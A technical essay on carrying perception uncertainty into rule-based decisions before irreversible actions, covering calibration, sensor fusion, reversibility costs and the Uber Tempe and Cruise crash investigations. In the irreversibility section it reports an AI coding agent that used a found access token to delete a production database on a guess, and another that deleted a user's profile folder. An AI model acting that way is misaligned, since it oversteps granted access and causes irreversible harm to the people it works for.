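# Carrying perceptual uncertainty into symbolic inference for irreversible decisions

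## Perception, facts, rules and irreversible actions

Many automated systems combine perception software with reasoning software. Perception software, usually a trained neural network, turns raw input such as a camera image, a voice recording or a screenshot into a statement about the world. Its outputs come with degrees of confidence and are sometimes wrong. Reasoning software applies rules to these statements and selects an action. Warehouse robots, driverless cars and software agents built on language models all work roughly this way. The difficulty is that perception yields "probably" while most reasoning software accepts only "yes" or "no", and some of the resulting actions can't be undone.

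For example, an agent that manages a company's storage drives may permanently wipe one to free up space. Its work has six stages.

1. The *input* is what arrives from outside: the pixels of a management console, the text of a log.
2. A *reading* is what a perception model reports about one input, with whatever measure of uncertainty comes with it. "Drive 7 is idle, 0.95" is a reading.
3. A *fact* is a discrete statement that a reasoner can use in a rule, such as idle(drive7).
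4. A *rule* derives further statements from facts: if a drive is scratch, idle and backed up, the agent may wipe it.
5. The *decision* is the choice among the options open at that moment, which here are to wipe, to check again or to leave the drive alone.
6. The *action* changes the world.

A pipeline makes a *hard decision* when it passes on only the chosen label ("idle"), and a *soft decision* when it passes on the graded support for each label ("idle 0.95, busy 0.05"). A *handoff* is the passing of a result from one step, tool or agent to the next. Pipelines usually drop the graded support at the handoff from reading to fact.

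In robotics, *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (Durrant-Whyte, 2001) distinguishes the state of nature (what is really the case), the observation, and the decision rule, a function that maps observations to a state. For Drive 7, the state of nature is whether it is busy or idle, regardless of what the console shows. The fact in the reasoner's memory is the output of a decision rule, even if nobody wrote the rule down and the code simply takes the top label.

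### What a reasoner can do with a plain fact

Automated planning shows most clearly how little a plain fact contains. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines a fact as a variable paired with a value, and a state as a complete set of such pairs. An action is applicable when every pair in its precondition also appears in the state. The planner therefore checks only whether the state contains a pair such as "status of drive 7: idle", and that pair has no place to record the 0.95.

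Valid deduction preserves truth, so true facts lead to true conclusions however many steps the deduction takes. An engineer can therefore prove in advance that no chain of rules will wipe a busy drive as long as the facts are right, and can later trace which facts led to each action.

A shield is a software layer that blocks an agent's action when it would break a formal specification. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception. For example, a shield that forbids wiping busy drives will still allow a busy drive to be wiped if perception has labelled it idle.

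A reasoner given plain facts also cannot tell which of its premises is least certain, so it has no basis for choosing which one to check. Nor can it recognize when several small doubts add up to a larger one. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) describes these limitations as typical of methods that couple neural networks to symbolic reasoning, since they treat perception as a yes-or-no mapping and so cannot seek more information when the uncertainty is too high to commit.

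### The drive in numbers

The agent's operator permits a wipe on three conditions. The drive must carry the label "scratch", which marks a drive for temporary files; it must be idle, with no process using it; and it must be backed up, with a good copy elsewhere. For drive 7 the perception model returns these readings:

| Fact | Reading |
|---|---|
| scratch(drive7) | 0.92 |
| idle(drive7) | 0.95 |
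| backed_up(drive7) | 0.90 |

The pipeline turns any reading of 0.90 or more into a fact. All three readings meet this threshold, and the rule engine, a program that applies if-then rules to stored facts, concludes "wipe".

Suppose the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 92% of the statements given 0.92 are true. (Real models are often not calibrated.) Suppose also that the three facts are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. Then the probability that all three are true is 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.787. In about 21 cases out of 100, the agent would wipe a drive that fails at least one condition. Each fact reached the cut-off, but the wipe depends on all three being true, and the probability of that is well below the cut-off.

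Multiplying the premises' probabilities is valid only if the premises are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains, the probability of "A and B" is not determined by the probabilities of A and B alone. Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. For the drive, that sum is 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.23, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.77. The probability is exactly 0.77 if no drive has more than one of the three errors. It can be at most 0.90, the probability of the weakest premise, and reaches that only if every drive wrongly labeled "scratch" or "idle" also lacks a backup. Assuming independence gives about 0.79, near the bottom of that range.

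The rule is also a premise. Here it adds no uncertainty because it is the operator's own policy, but a rule that was guessed or learned from data would add its own term to the sum.

A stricter cut-off has limited benefit because the bound grows with the number of premises. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is an extreme case. In a lottery of a thousand tickets with one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, and so does the same statement about every other ticket. A reasoner that admits all these statements as facts can validly derive that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Even with only 69 independent facts, each with a probability of 0.99, an agent is slightly more likely than not to have at least one wrong.

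A false "scratch" label is an ordinary mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a case for which the only evidence is a developer's Reddit post from August 2026. The developer had asked a coding agent for a backup, and the agent mistook the user's profile folder for a misplaced temporary copy and deleted it.

### Noise and ignorance

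A reading of 0.90 for "backed up" can fall short of certainty for two kinds of reason. The screenshot may be blurred, or the console may refresh so seldom that its display is often stale. Uncertainty of this kind, which comes from chance or noise in the input, is called *aleatory* (machine-learning papers mostly write "aleatoric"). Or the model may never have seen this console's icons, in which case the uncertainty comes from its own lack of knowledge and is called *epistemic*. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the usual distinction, which is that epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatory uncertainty is not.

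The same paper shows that this gloss is unreliable. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses left, and the statement is certainly true under one and certainly false under the other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for the school that measures it by disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but close to its minimum for the school that counts them. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which supposedly separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a tool that prints both may be printing one quantity twice. The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a model that tracks more hidden variables can often resolve what a simpler one treats as noise.

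Before wiping a drive, it is more useful to ask which observation would remove the doubt than to ask which kind of uncertainty it is. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes this question precise. In Young's construction, a hidden coin flip decides the labels in one region, while all the training data comes from another region where the labels are unrelated noise. The uncertainty about the first region is purely epistemic, since anyone who knew the result of the flip would have none. It stays at one bit however much data arrives from the second region, but a single observation from the first removes it.

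The drive case is similar to one in which a console shows a green tick whenever a backup job finishes, even if the resulting archive is unreadable. A thousand more screenshots of the tick wouldn't help determine whether the archive is readable, but one test restore would. Young's case is extreme. If the usual data source occasionally samples the region that matters, more of the same data helps, but the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to how often it samples that region.

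Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are even harder to separate when an agent can ask questions. Asking the drive's owner what a vague instruction meant can resolve ambiguity that seemed irreducible.

### Irreversibility as a matter of cost

An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo after learning more. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has recorded from what it has done. Software can always roll back the record by truncating the context, but the agent's effects on the world can be only partly reversed. A chatbot's error is therefore usually a misstatement that the user can discard, whereas an agent's error changes the state of the world. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that in a task with many steps, an early irreversible step also limits the corrections available later.

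"At acceptable cost" makes the definition a matter of degree, which Canonaco and colleagues quantify with two budgets. The *weak* budget is the cost of the least costly recovery that might succeed from each possible outcome. The *strong* budget is the worst-case cost of a recovery plan that is guaranteed to succeed. In their example of a shopping agent, every step costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1. Placing an order has a weak budget of 12, because once the item has shipped, restoring the cart requires returning the item, searching for it again and adding it again. It has no finite strong budget, because the item may sell out before the agent can add it again, and the agent may then have to repeat the search any number of times. The paper suggests that actions without an acceptable strong budget may call for human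 approval.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a prior state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever acted must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The third condition is why a backup can restore a deleted file but cannot recall a sent email. Where exact restoration fails, compensation such as a refund may still be possible. Waghmare and Sufi also drafted a registry that sorts 536 tools for AI agents into five reversibility classes. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more cautious. Judgements about whether an action is reversible are evidently fallible too.

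Whether an action can be undone can depend on how a system is designed. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to delete a production volume at the hosting company Railway. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion took effect at once because it was made through the programming interface, whereas the dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo it.

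The agent had treated an unsupported assumption as fact. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes its later message that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging area, where developers test changes. The backups seemed to be gone as well. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports the founder's account that they were stored on the same volume as the live data.

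Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026), and extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface. The deletion was still irreversible in the sense that matters for a decision. Neither the agent nor its owner could have restored the data alone, so the second of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions was not met, and nobody at PocketOS could have counted on Railway recovering it.

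Even a deliberate wipe of a drive is final only relative to the effort someone puts into recovering the data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's guide to erasing drives, defines the goal as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort".

An agent can use evidence that arrives after an easily reversible action to correct a mistake, but before an irreversible action it must rely on the evidence it already has. Economists have long treated the lost chance to wait and learn as a separate cost, so an irreversible action needs a stronger justification. *Metis AI* (2026) traces this idea from Arrow and Fisher (1974) to Dixit and Pindyck (1994).

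If a current, readable copy of the drive exists elsewhere, a mistaken wipe only takes time to reverse. Otherwise, the data may be lost permanently. The permission to wipe and the ability to recover from a mistake therefore both depend on the same 0.90 reading for "backed up". In the one case in ten where that reading is wrong, the agent has neither permission to wipe the drive nor a way to restore it.

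### Where the methods come from

Three families of methods keep numerical measures of uncertainty attached to facts while a system reasons. Two of them were used early in *sensor fusion*, which combines several sensors' reports on one object and developed around military tracking and surveillance. Its main tool is Bayes' theorem. Durrant-Whyte's notes use probability almost entirely, but they also list alternatives, including "evidential reasoning". The best-known theory under that name is Dempster-Shafer theory, which began with the statistician Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s. Glenn Shafer gave it its present form in a 1976 book.

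The third family, *probabilistic logic*, grew out of logic programming, which took shape in the 1970s with the language Prolog. In logic programming, a programmer states facts and rules, and the machine derives what follows from them. Statistical relational learning later combined such languages with probabilities estimated from data. The results include Markov logic and DeepProbLog. In DeepProbLog, a neural network supplies the probability of a fact. Marra and colleagues describe such *neural predicates* as a common interface between networks and symbols.

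Sensor fusion and probabilistic logic started from different problems. Sensor fusion typically combines many reports about one thing, such as reports from a console, a log and a disk monitor about whether drive 7 is idle. Probabilistic logic uses a rule to combine many different facts. Durrant-Whyte made a similar distinction between numerical fusion and the "decisional" levels above it, and warned that a fixed hierarchy of levels is poorly suited to autonomous systems. An agent with a wipe command has to combine reports about each fact and apply rules to those facts.

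## How uncertainty is lost when readings become facts

The 0.95 attached to "drive 7 is idle" can disappear at several points between the perception model and the rule engine. Each kind of loss leaves traces in the code and the logs.

### Five kinds of loss

Uncertainty is lost most directly when the model's score is reduced to a label, because the planner then can't distinguish a drive rated 0.51 idle from one rated 0.99. To detect this, an engineer can blur a screenshot in small steps and track the model's score and the agent's behavior. If the score falls steadily while the behavior stays the same and then suddenly reverses, the planner is probably receiving only labels.

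The drive agent does slightly better because it rejects readings below 0.90. But it applies this cut-off to each fact before combining them, so drive 7 passes with a joint probability of only 0.79. Suppose drive 8 has readings of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.89. Its joint probability is 0.87, again assuming independence, but the agent refuses to wipe it because one reading is just below the cut-off. The agent therefore wipes the drive that is less likely to qualify. Multiplying the logged readings for each decision and sorting the decisions by the product will reveal such cases.

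Many classifiers assign scores that sum to 1 across a fixed list of labels. If the only labels are "idle" and "busy", a drive that is rebuilding itself after a disk failure must be labelled one or the other. A high score for "idle" then means only that "idle" fits better than "busy", and both may fit badly. Confident readings on irrelevant inputs, such as a screenshot of a login page, are a sign of this problem. Adding an "unknown" label helps only if the rules treat it as ignorance. Prolog and similar languages treat a statement as false when they can't derive it, so a rule that permits a wipe when a drive is "not busy" will also permit one when the drive's state is unknown.

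Uncertainty also disappears when a new label overwrites the old ones. If the console showed drive 7 as busy at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10 and as idle at 10:15, a store that keeps only the current value records only "idle". The drive may have finished its work, or the last reading may be a glitch, and the earlier readings would help to tell which. In the logs, this fault shows up as a flickering label whose current value every later step treats as settled. Sometimes an estimate built up over time, such as an object's speed, resets whenever the label changes.

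Finally, a number can be passed from one component to another without its meaning. A 0.90 for "backed up" may be a calibrated probability, a classifier's share of the total score, the similarity between a screenshot and a stored template, or the fraction of backup jobs that finished. All four lie between 0 and 1, so a type check won't reject the wrong one. Typically, the agent starts acting much more or less often after someone replaces a component with an equally accurate one. Scales can even run in opposite directions. Cruise (2024), then the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, disclosed in a regulatory filing that its software ranked collisions so that lower numbers meant a greater risk of injury, whereas lower numbers on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale mean lesser injuries. There is no sign that anyone confused the two, but a component that read one scale as the other would treat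 the worst collisions as the mildest.

### Why later steps cannot restore it

The *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, explains why these losses are permanent. It concerns *mutual information*, the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another on average. Let X be the real state of the drive, Y the screenshot, and Z a label or score that software computes from Y alone. Then

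I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

No computation on the screenshot, however elaborate, can output more information about the drive than the screenshot contains. Each later step is limited in the same way by the input it receives.

Suppose a calibrated model assigns half of all drives a 0.99 probability of being backed up and the other half 0.81. An agent that receives these scores can wipe only the first group, and 1% of the drives it wipes will lack a backup. An agent that receives only the label "backed up" for every drive cannot tell the two groups apart, and if it wipes them all, 10% will lack a backup. The average remaining uncertainty about whether a drive is backed up is 0.39 bits with the scores and 0.47 bits with the label alone, so a difference of only 0.08 bits here separates an error rate of 1% from one of 10%.

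The inequality covers only what software computes from the same input, so a second source, such as a backup log, can still add information. A summary can also keep all the relevant information. If a score equals the exact probability of "idle" given the screenshot, that single number retains everything the screenshot could contribute to the question of whether "idle" is true.

### The price of hard decisions

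Designers of sensor networks have studied hard and soft decisions since the 1980s, when sending data from distributed radars was expensive. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) describes the standard setting, in which several sensors observe the same thing and each sends a short message to a fusion center, which chooses between two hypotheses. In the paper's example, each sensor sends one bit, the sign of its noisy measurement. If the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the center's best rule is a majority vote.

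A majority vote ignores how strong each sensor's evidence was. Suppose a console and a log each give 0.6 for "idle", while a disk monitor gives 0.01. Hard decisions make it two votes to one for "idle". Soft decisions allow the agent to convert the readings to odds and multiply them: 1.5 × 1.5 × 1/99 is about 0.023, so the probability that the drive is idle is only about 2%. (This assumes that idle and busy were equally likely beforehand, that the readings are calibrated and that the three sources err independently.)

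For large numbers of sensors, the loss from reducing each reading to one bit can be calculated exactly in some cases. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, proved that estimating the mean of normally distributed measurements from one bit each takes at least π/2, or about 1.57, times as many measurements as estimating it to the same accuracy from the full values.

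The factor of 1.57 comes from comparing a full measurement with a single bit that records only whether the measurement is positive. If a weak signal shifts the mean by a small amount d, against noise with standard deviation σ, a full measurement has a signal-to-noise ratio of d/σ. With a cut-off at zero, a measurement is positive half the time without the signal. The signal raises that probability by about 0.399 × d/σ, where 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at its center. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 0.399/0.5 = 0.798 times that of the full measurement. The number of measurements needed grows with the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so detection with single bits takes 1/0.798² = 1.57 times as many. *Line Spectrum Estimation and Detection with Few-bit ADCs* (2023) gives the same factor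 for the loss of signal-to-noise ratio when a receiver looks for weak signals with one bit and a threshold of zero.

These conditions are favorable because the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sample is large, and the cut-off is close to the true mean. In Kipnis and Duchi's scheme, the sensors use earlier bits to move the cut-off close to the mean, and a single adjustment is enough. A fixed cut-off two or more standard deviations away retains less than 15% of the efficiency, so the system needs more than six times as many measurements. A badly placed threshold can therefore reduce efficiency far more than thresholding itself does. Kipnis and Duchi also stress that choosing between a few fixed hypotheses, such as "idle" and "busy", follows different rules from estimating a mean, so the 1.57 doesn't estimate the drive agent's loss. The agent also can't make up the loss by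 taking fifty screenshots of one stale console, because their errors are not independent.

Hard decisions make sense where communication is constrained. Soft combining performs better, according to *Distributed Optimal Quantization and Power Allocation for Sensor Detection Via Consensus* (2015), but it is more complex and uses more of the sensors' limited power and channel capacity. A few extra bits may be enough, since Chamberland and Veeravalli report that in most detection problems the first few bits hold most of the information in a measurement. Simulations in *Multi-bit Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals over Error-Prone Reporting Channels* (2024) showed that more bits per sensor improve detection even when the channel corrupts some of them.

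With a fixed budget of bits, many crude sensors can outperform a few precise ones. According to Chamberland and Veeravalli, one-bit sensors are optimal if a single bit retains more than half of a full measurement's Chernoff information, which determines how fast errors become rarer as sensors are added. For a weak signal in normally distributed noise, one bit retains about 64%. But this argument depends on scarce bandwidth and a supply of independent sensors. An agent running on one computer needs almost no extra bandwidth to pass on "0.95" along with "idle", and it usually has only a handful of sources.

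### Evidence from accidents

Two crashes of self-driving cars show what these losses can do. Accident investigators can use time-stamped logs to establish which label a system held at each moment, which rule it applied and what it did next. But each investigation covers one event, chosen because it ended badly, so its report can't show how often the same fault occurs without harm. Investigators can test what a different design would have done only by simulation or reenactment. The published accounts of both crashes also give labels without confidence values, so outsiders can't tell whether the software computed graded scores and then dropped them.

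### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined the software. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the technical account, and *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives its conclusions.

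The software labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The label usually implied a goal. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was generally to continue along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and from its earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

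| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (first radar detection) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
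| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman until the impact, and her successive positions showed her crossing the road toward the car's lane, whatever label she had. The software tied those positions to the label, so it discarded the earlier ones whenever the label changed. When an object switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second, the classifier evidently can't identify it, but the path prediction used only one definite label at a time. Although the software had a label for unknown objects, a rule wrongly treated them as stationary.

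At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms could cause needless extreme maneuvers. The car traveled about 60 feet in that second. When the delay ended, avoiding the collision still required harder braking than the design allowed, so the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, without full braking to reduce the force of the impact. The car struck the woman at 39 mph. The delay served as a second check on a doubtful reading, but it used up most of the time in which braking could still have helped.

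The NTSB did not name labeling as the probable cause. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. She was streaming a television show and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed these contributing factors:

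- Uber's risk assessment was inadequate, its oversight of operators was ineffective, and it did too little to counter their complacency. The NTSB attributed all of this to an inadequate safety culture.
- The pedestrian, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department provided insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The NTSB addressed labeling in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risks of its software's limitations. One limitation was that the software didn't allow for jaywalking. Even if it had correctly labeled her a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing there, though it might have predicted the crossing from her movement if that label had stayed constant. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo's simulations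 suggested that it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB determines a "probable cause" as a basis for safety recommendations, not to assign fault or blame.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, this version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation supports the redesign as a whole but doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped, because the new version included other changes and labeled the pedestrian correctly.

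### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause, and Cruise's filing includes a redacted copy of the analysis.

After a collision, the car's software had to classify the impact as front, rear, left or right, using its record of the object's position just before the impact. The pedestrian was low on the ground and mostly hidden from the relevant lidar (laser) sensors, which could detect only a raised leg extending toward the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact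 was to pull over into the outermost lane.

Exponent identified this misjudgment as the root cause of the second movement. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The decision to move therefore rested on two errors that the software treated as facts.

As in Tempe, the software had trouble identifying the pedestrian, and it labelled her as one only intermittently before the impact. Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the second movement. This is because, after a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. Cruise had chosen a cautious default for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but apparently not for uncertainty about the location of the impact. Exponent's description lists four impact locations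 and no "undetermined", although the redactions may conceal one.

Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, combines the published timelines in an independent analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and lists evidence available after the misjudgment. A wheel spun because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. The software did not infer from either that a person was trapped. The car stopped because a mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a general fault response. Without that response, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote assistance staff, who were connected within five seconds of the impact.

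Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data were complete. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. That warning applies less to the finding about the side impact, because the finding counts against Cruise's own product. Cruise reported the same finding to federal regulators in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 units of the driving software. It later said that Exponent's causal findings agreed with its internal analysis.

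Information was also lost at a handoff between people. The remote assistance contractors saw the pedestrian on the hood and heard the bumps, but they called the event a "minor collision", so Cruise's incident team graded it "Sev-1". About 45 minutes after the crash, contractors at the scene noted blood on the ground and signs that the car had moved. Cruise did not raise the grade to "Sev-0", its label for a major accident with injury, until two hours after the crash.

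## Getting a usable measure of uncertainty from perception

The probability of 0.787 for drive 7 depended on the perception model's numbers being calibrated. Passing on those numbers gains little if they are wrong, so an engineer has to check how often the model is right when it outputs 0.90, and then correct the number or replace it with a better measure.

### Why a softmax score is not a probability of being right

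A neural network that classifies images ends by computing one raw score, or *logit*, for each label. The *softmax* function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax outputs look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't take into account how often the network is right. It also uses only the differences between logits, so logits of 1 and −2 give the top label the same 0.95 as logits of 12 and 9. A label can therefore score high without fitting the input well.

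Training pushes the scores toward true frequencies because the usual loss, the negative log-likelihood, is lowest on average when the outputs equal the real probabilities. But the training set is finite, and once a network labels almost all of it correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by becoming more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper network's confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the loss and its probabilities were getting worse.

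### Measuring the mismatch

Suppose an engineer takes ten old readings of "backed up" and checks each one with a test restore.

| Probability given | Readings | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of readings in each group:

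ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so researchers usually group them into 10 or 15 ranges.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the reading was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The four correct readings at 0.90 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.60, the two correct readings contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total for the ten readings is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

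ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. Six of the ten readings were correct, so a model that gave 0.60 every time would have an ECE of zero, although that number would be useless for choosing which drives to wipe. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.225 of the model in the table. A third measure, the *AUROC*, captures only how well a model's scores separate correct readings from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model in the table gets 0.71, and the constant model gets 0.5, which is chance.

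An average over all readings can also hide errors in those of 0.90 or more, which are the only ones the agent acts on, so the engineer should check that group separately. If 0.90 for "backed up" really meant 0.80, drive 7's joint probability would fall from 0.787 to 0.70. Five readings are too few to tell whether 0.90 is accurate, because even a model that is right 90% of the time makes at least one mistake in 41% of samples of five. To show with 95% confidence that readings in some group are right at least 99% of the time, an engineer needs 299 independent checks without an error.

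### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by one number, the *temperature* T, before applying the softmax. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 for one of two labels becomes 0.81. The engineer picks the T that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on labeled examples that the network didn't train on. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fitting T took a fraction of a second, and the correction cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A correction with a matrix of parameters overfitted the small validation set and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

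Later components still receive one number per label, so the rest of the pipeline doesn't need to change. The main work is finding the correct label for each validation example, which for backups means running test restores. If a model doesn't expose its logits, the engineer can replace each score with the share of correct readings in its group, so that 0.90 becomes 0.80 in the table above. This method, *histogram binning*, reduced the same network's ECE to 2.66%.

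Temperature scaling assigns the same confidence to a correct reading and a wrong one if both have the same logits. It also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the validation examples.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points or different subsets of the data. The average of their outputs serves as the probability, and their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks give "backed up" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.60. The average is 0.90, the same as if all five gave 0.90, but the outlier suggests the training data didn't settle this case. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies. It is 0.14 bits for these five networks and would be zero if they all gave the same probability.

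An ensemble thus passes on two numbers, and a pipeline that accepts only one will lose the disagreement between the networks. Five networks also take about five times as much compute to train and run as one, and about five times the storage.

Disagreement among the networks is informative only if they agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, state this as an assumption, but training does not enforce it. For example, five networks all trained on screenshots of green ticks may agree perfectly that an unreadable archive is a good backup.

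### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onward, produces a set of labels instead of a better confidence score. The most common version has three steps.

1. Take n checked readings that played no part in training. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true label, so that bad misses score close to 1.
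2. Choose a tolerable error rate α. Sort the scores and find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, output every label whose own score (1 minus its probability) is at most q.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the n checked cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability that it is among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The model doesn't have to be calibrated or even good, but a bad model will produce large sets.

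Suppose the engineer has 99 checked readings and sets α to 0.05. Then k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.91, the sets include every label with a probability of at least 0.09. For drive 7, the sets are {scratch}, {idle} and {backed up, not backed up}. A rule engine can handle these sets by requiring the rule to hold for every combination of their labels. Here the rule fails for the combination that includes "not backed up", so the agent can see that it should check the backup.

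This takes very little computation, but the guarantee holds only on average across cases. Suppose half of all sets contain both labels. Those sets can't be wrong, so an overall error rate of 5% allows a 10% error rate among the single-label sets, which are the only ones the agent would act on. The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration readings, so an unlucky sample can produce a higher error rate.

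Errors also add up across facts, so three sets with a 95% guarantee each give only an 85% guarantee for the whole rule. To guarantee 95%, the engineer could allow each set an error rate of 1 in 60. But with fewer than 59 checked readings, the formula would then give a rank higher than the number of readings, and every set would have to include every label.

Exchangeability is a strong condition for a working agent. It fails if someone redesigns the console, and the agent's own wipes can break it by changing which drives remain.

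### Evidential deep learning

A single network can also try to report how much evidence it has. Sensoy and colleagues introduced evidential deep learning in 2018 with this aim. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K labels. These amounts define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a probability distribution over the possible label probabilities. In the original version, described by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, the calculation is

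α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ α_k, p_k = α_k / S, b_k = e_k / S, u = K / S

where p_k is the ordinary probability, b_k the support specific to label k, and u the mass left over for uncertainty. The support values and u add up to 1, so they have the same form as the belief functions of Dempster-Shafer theory.

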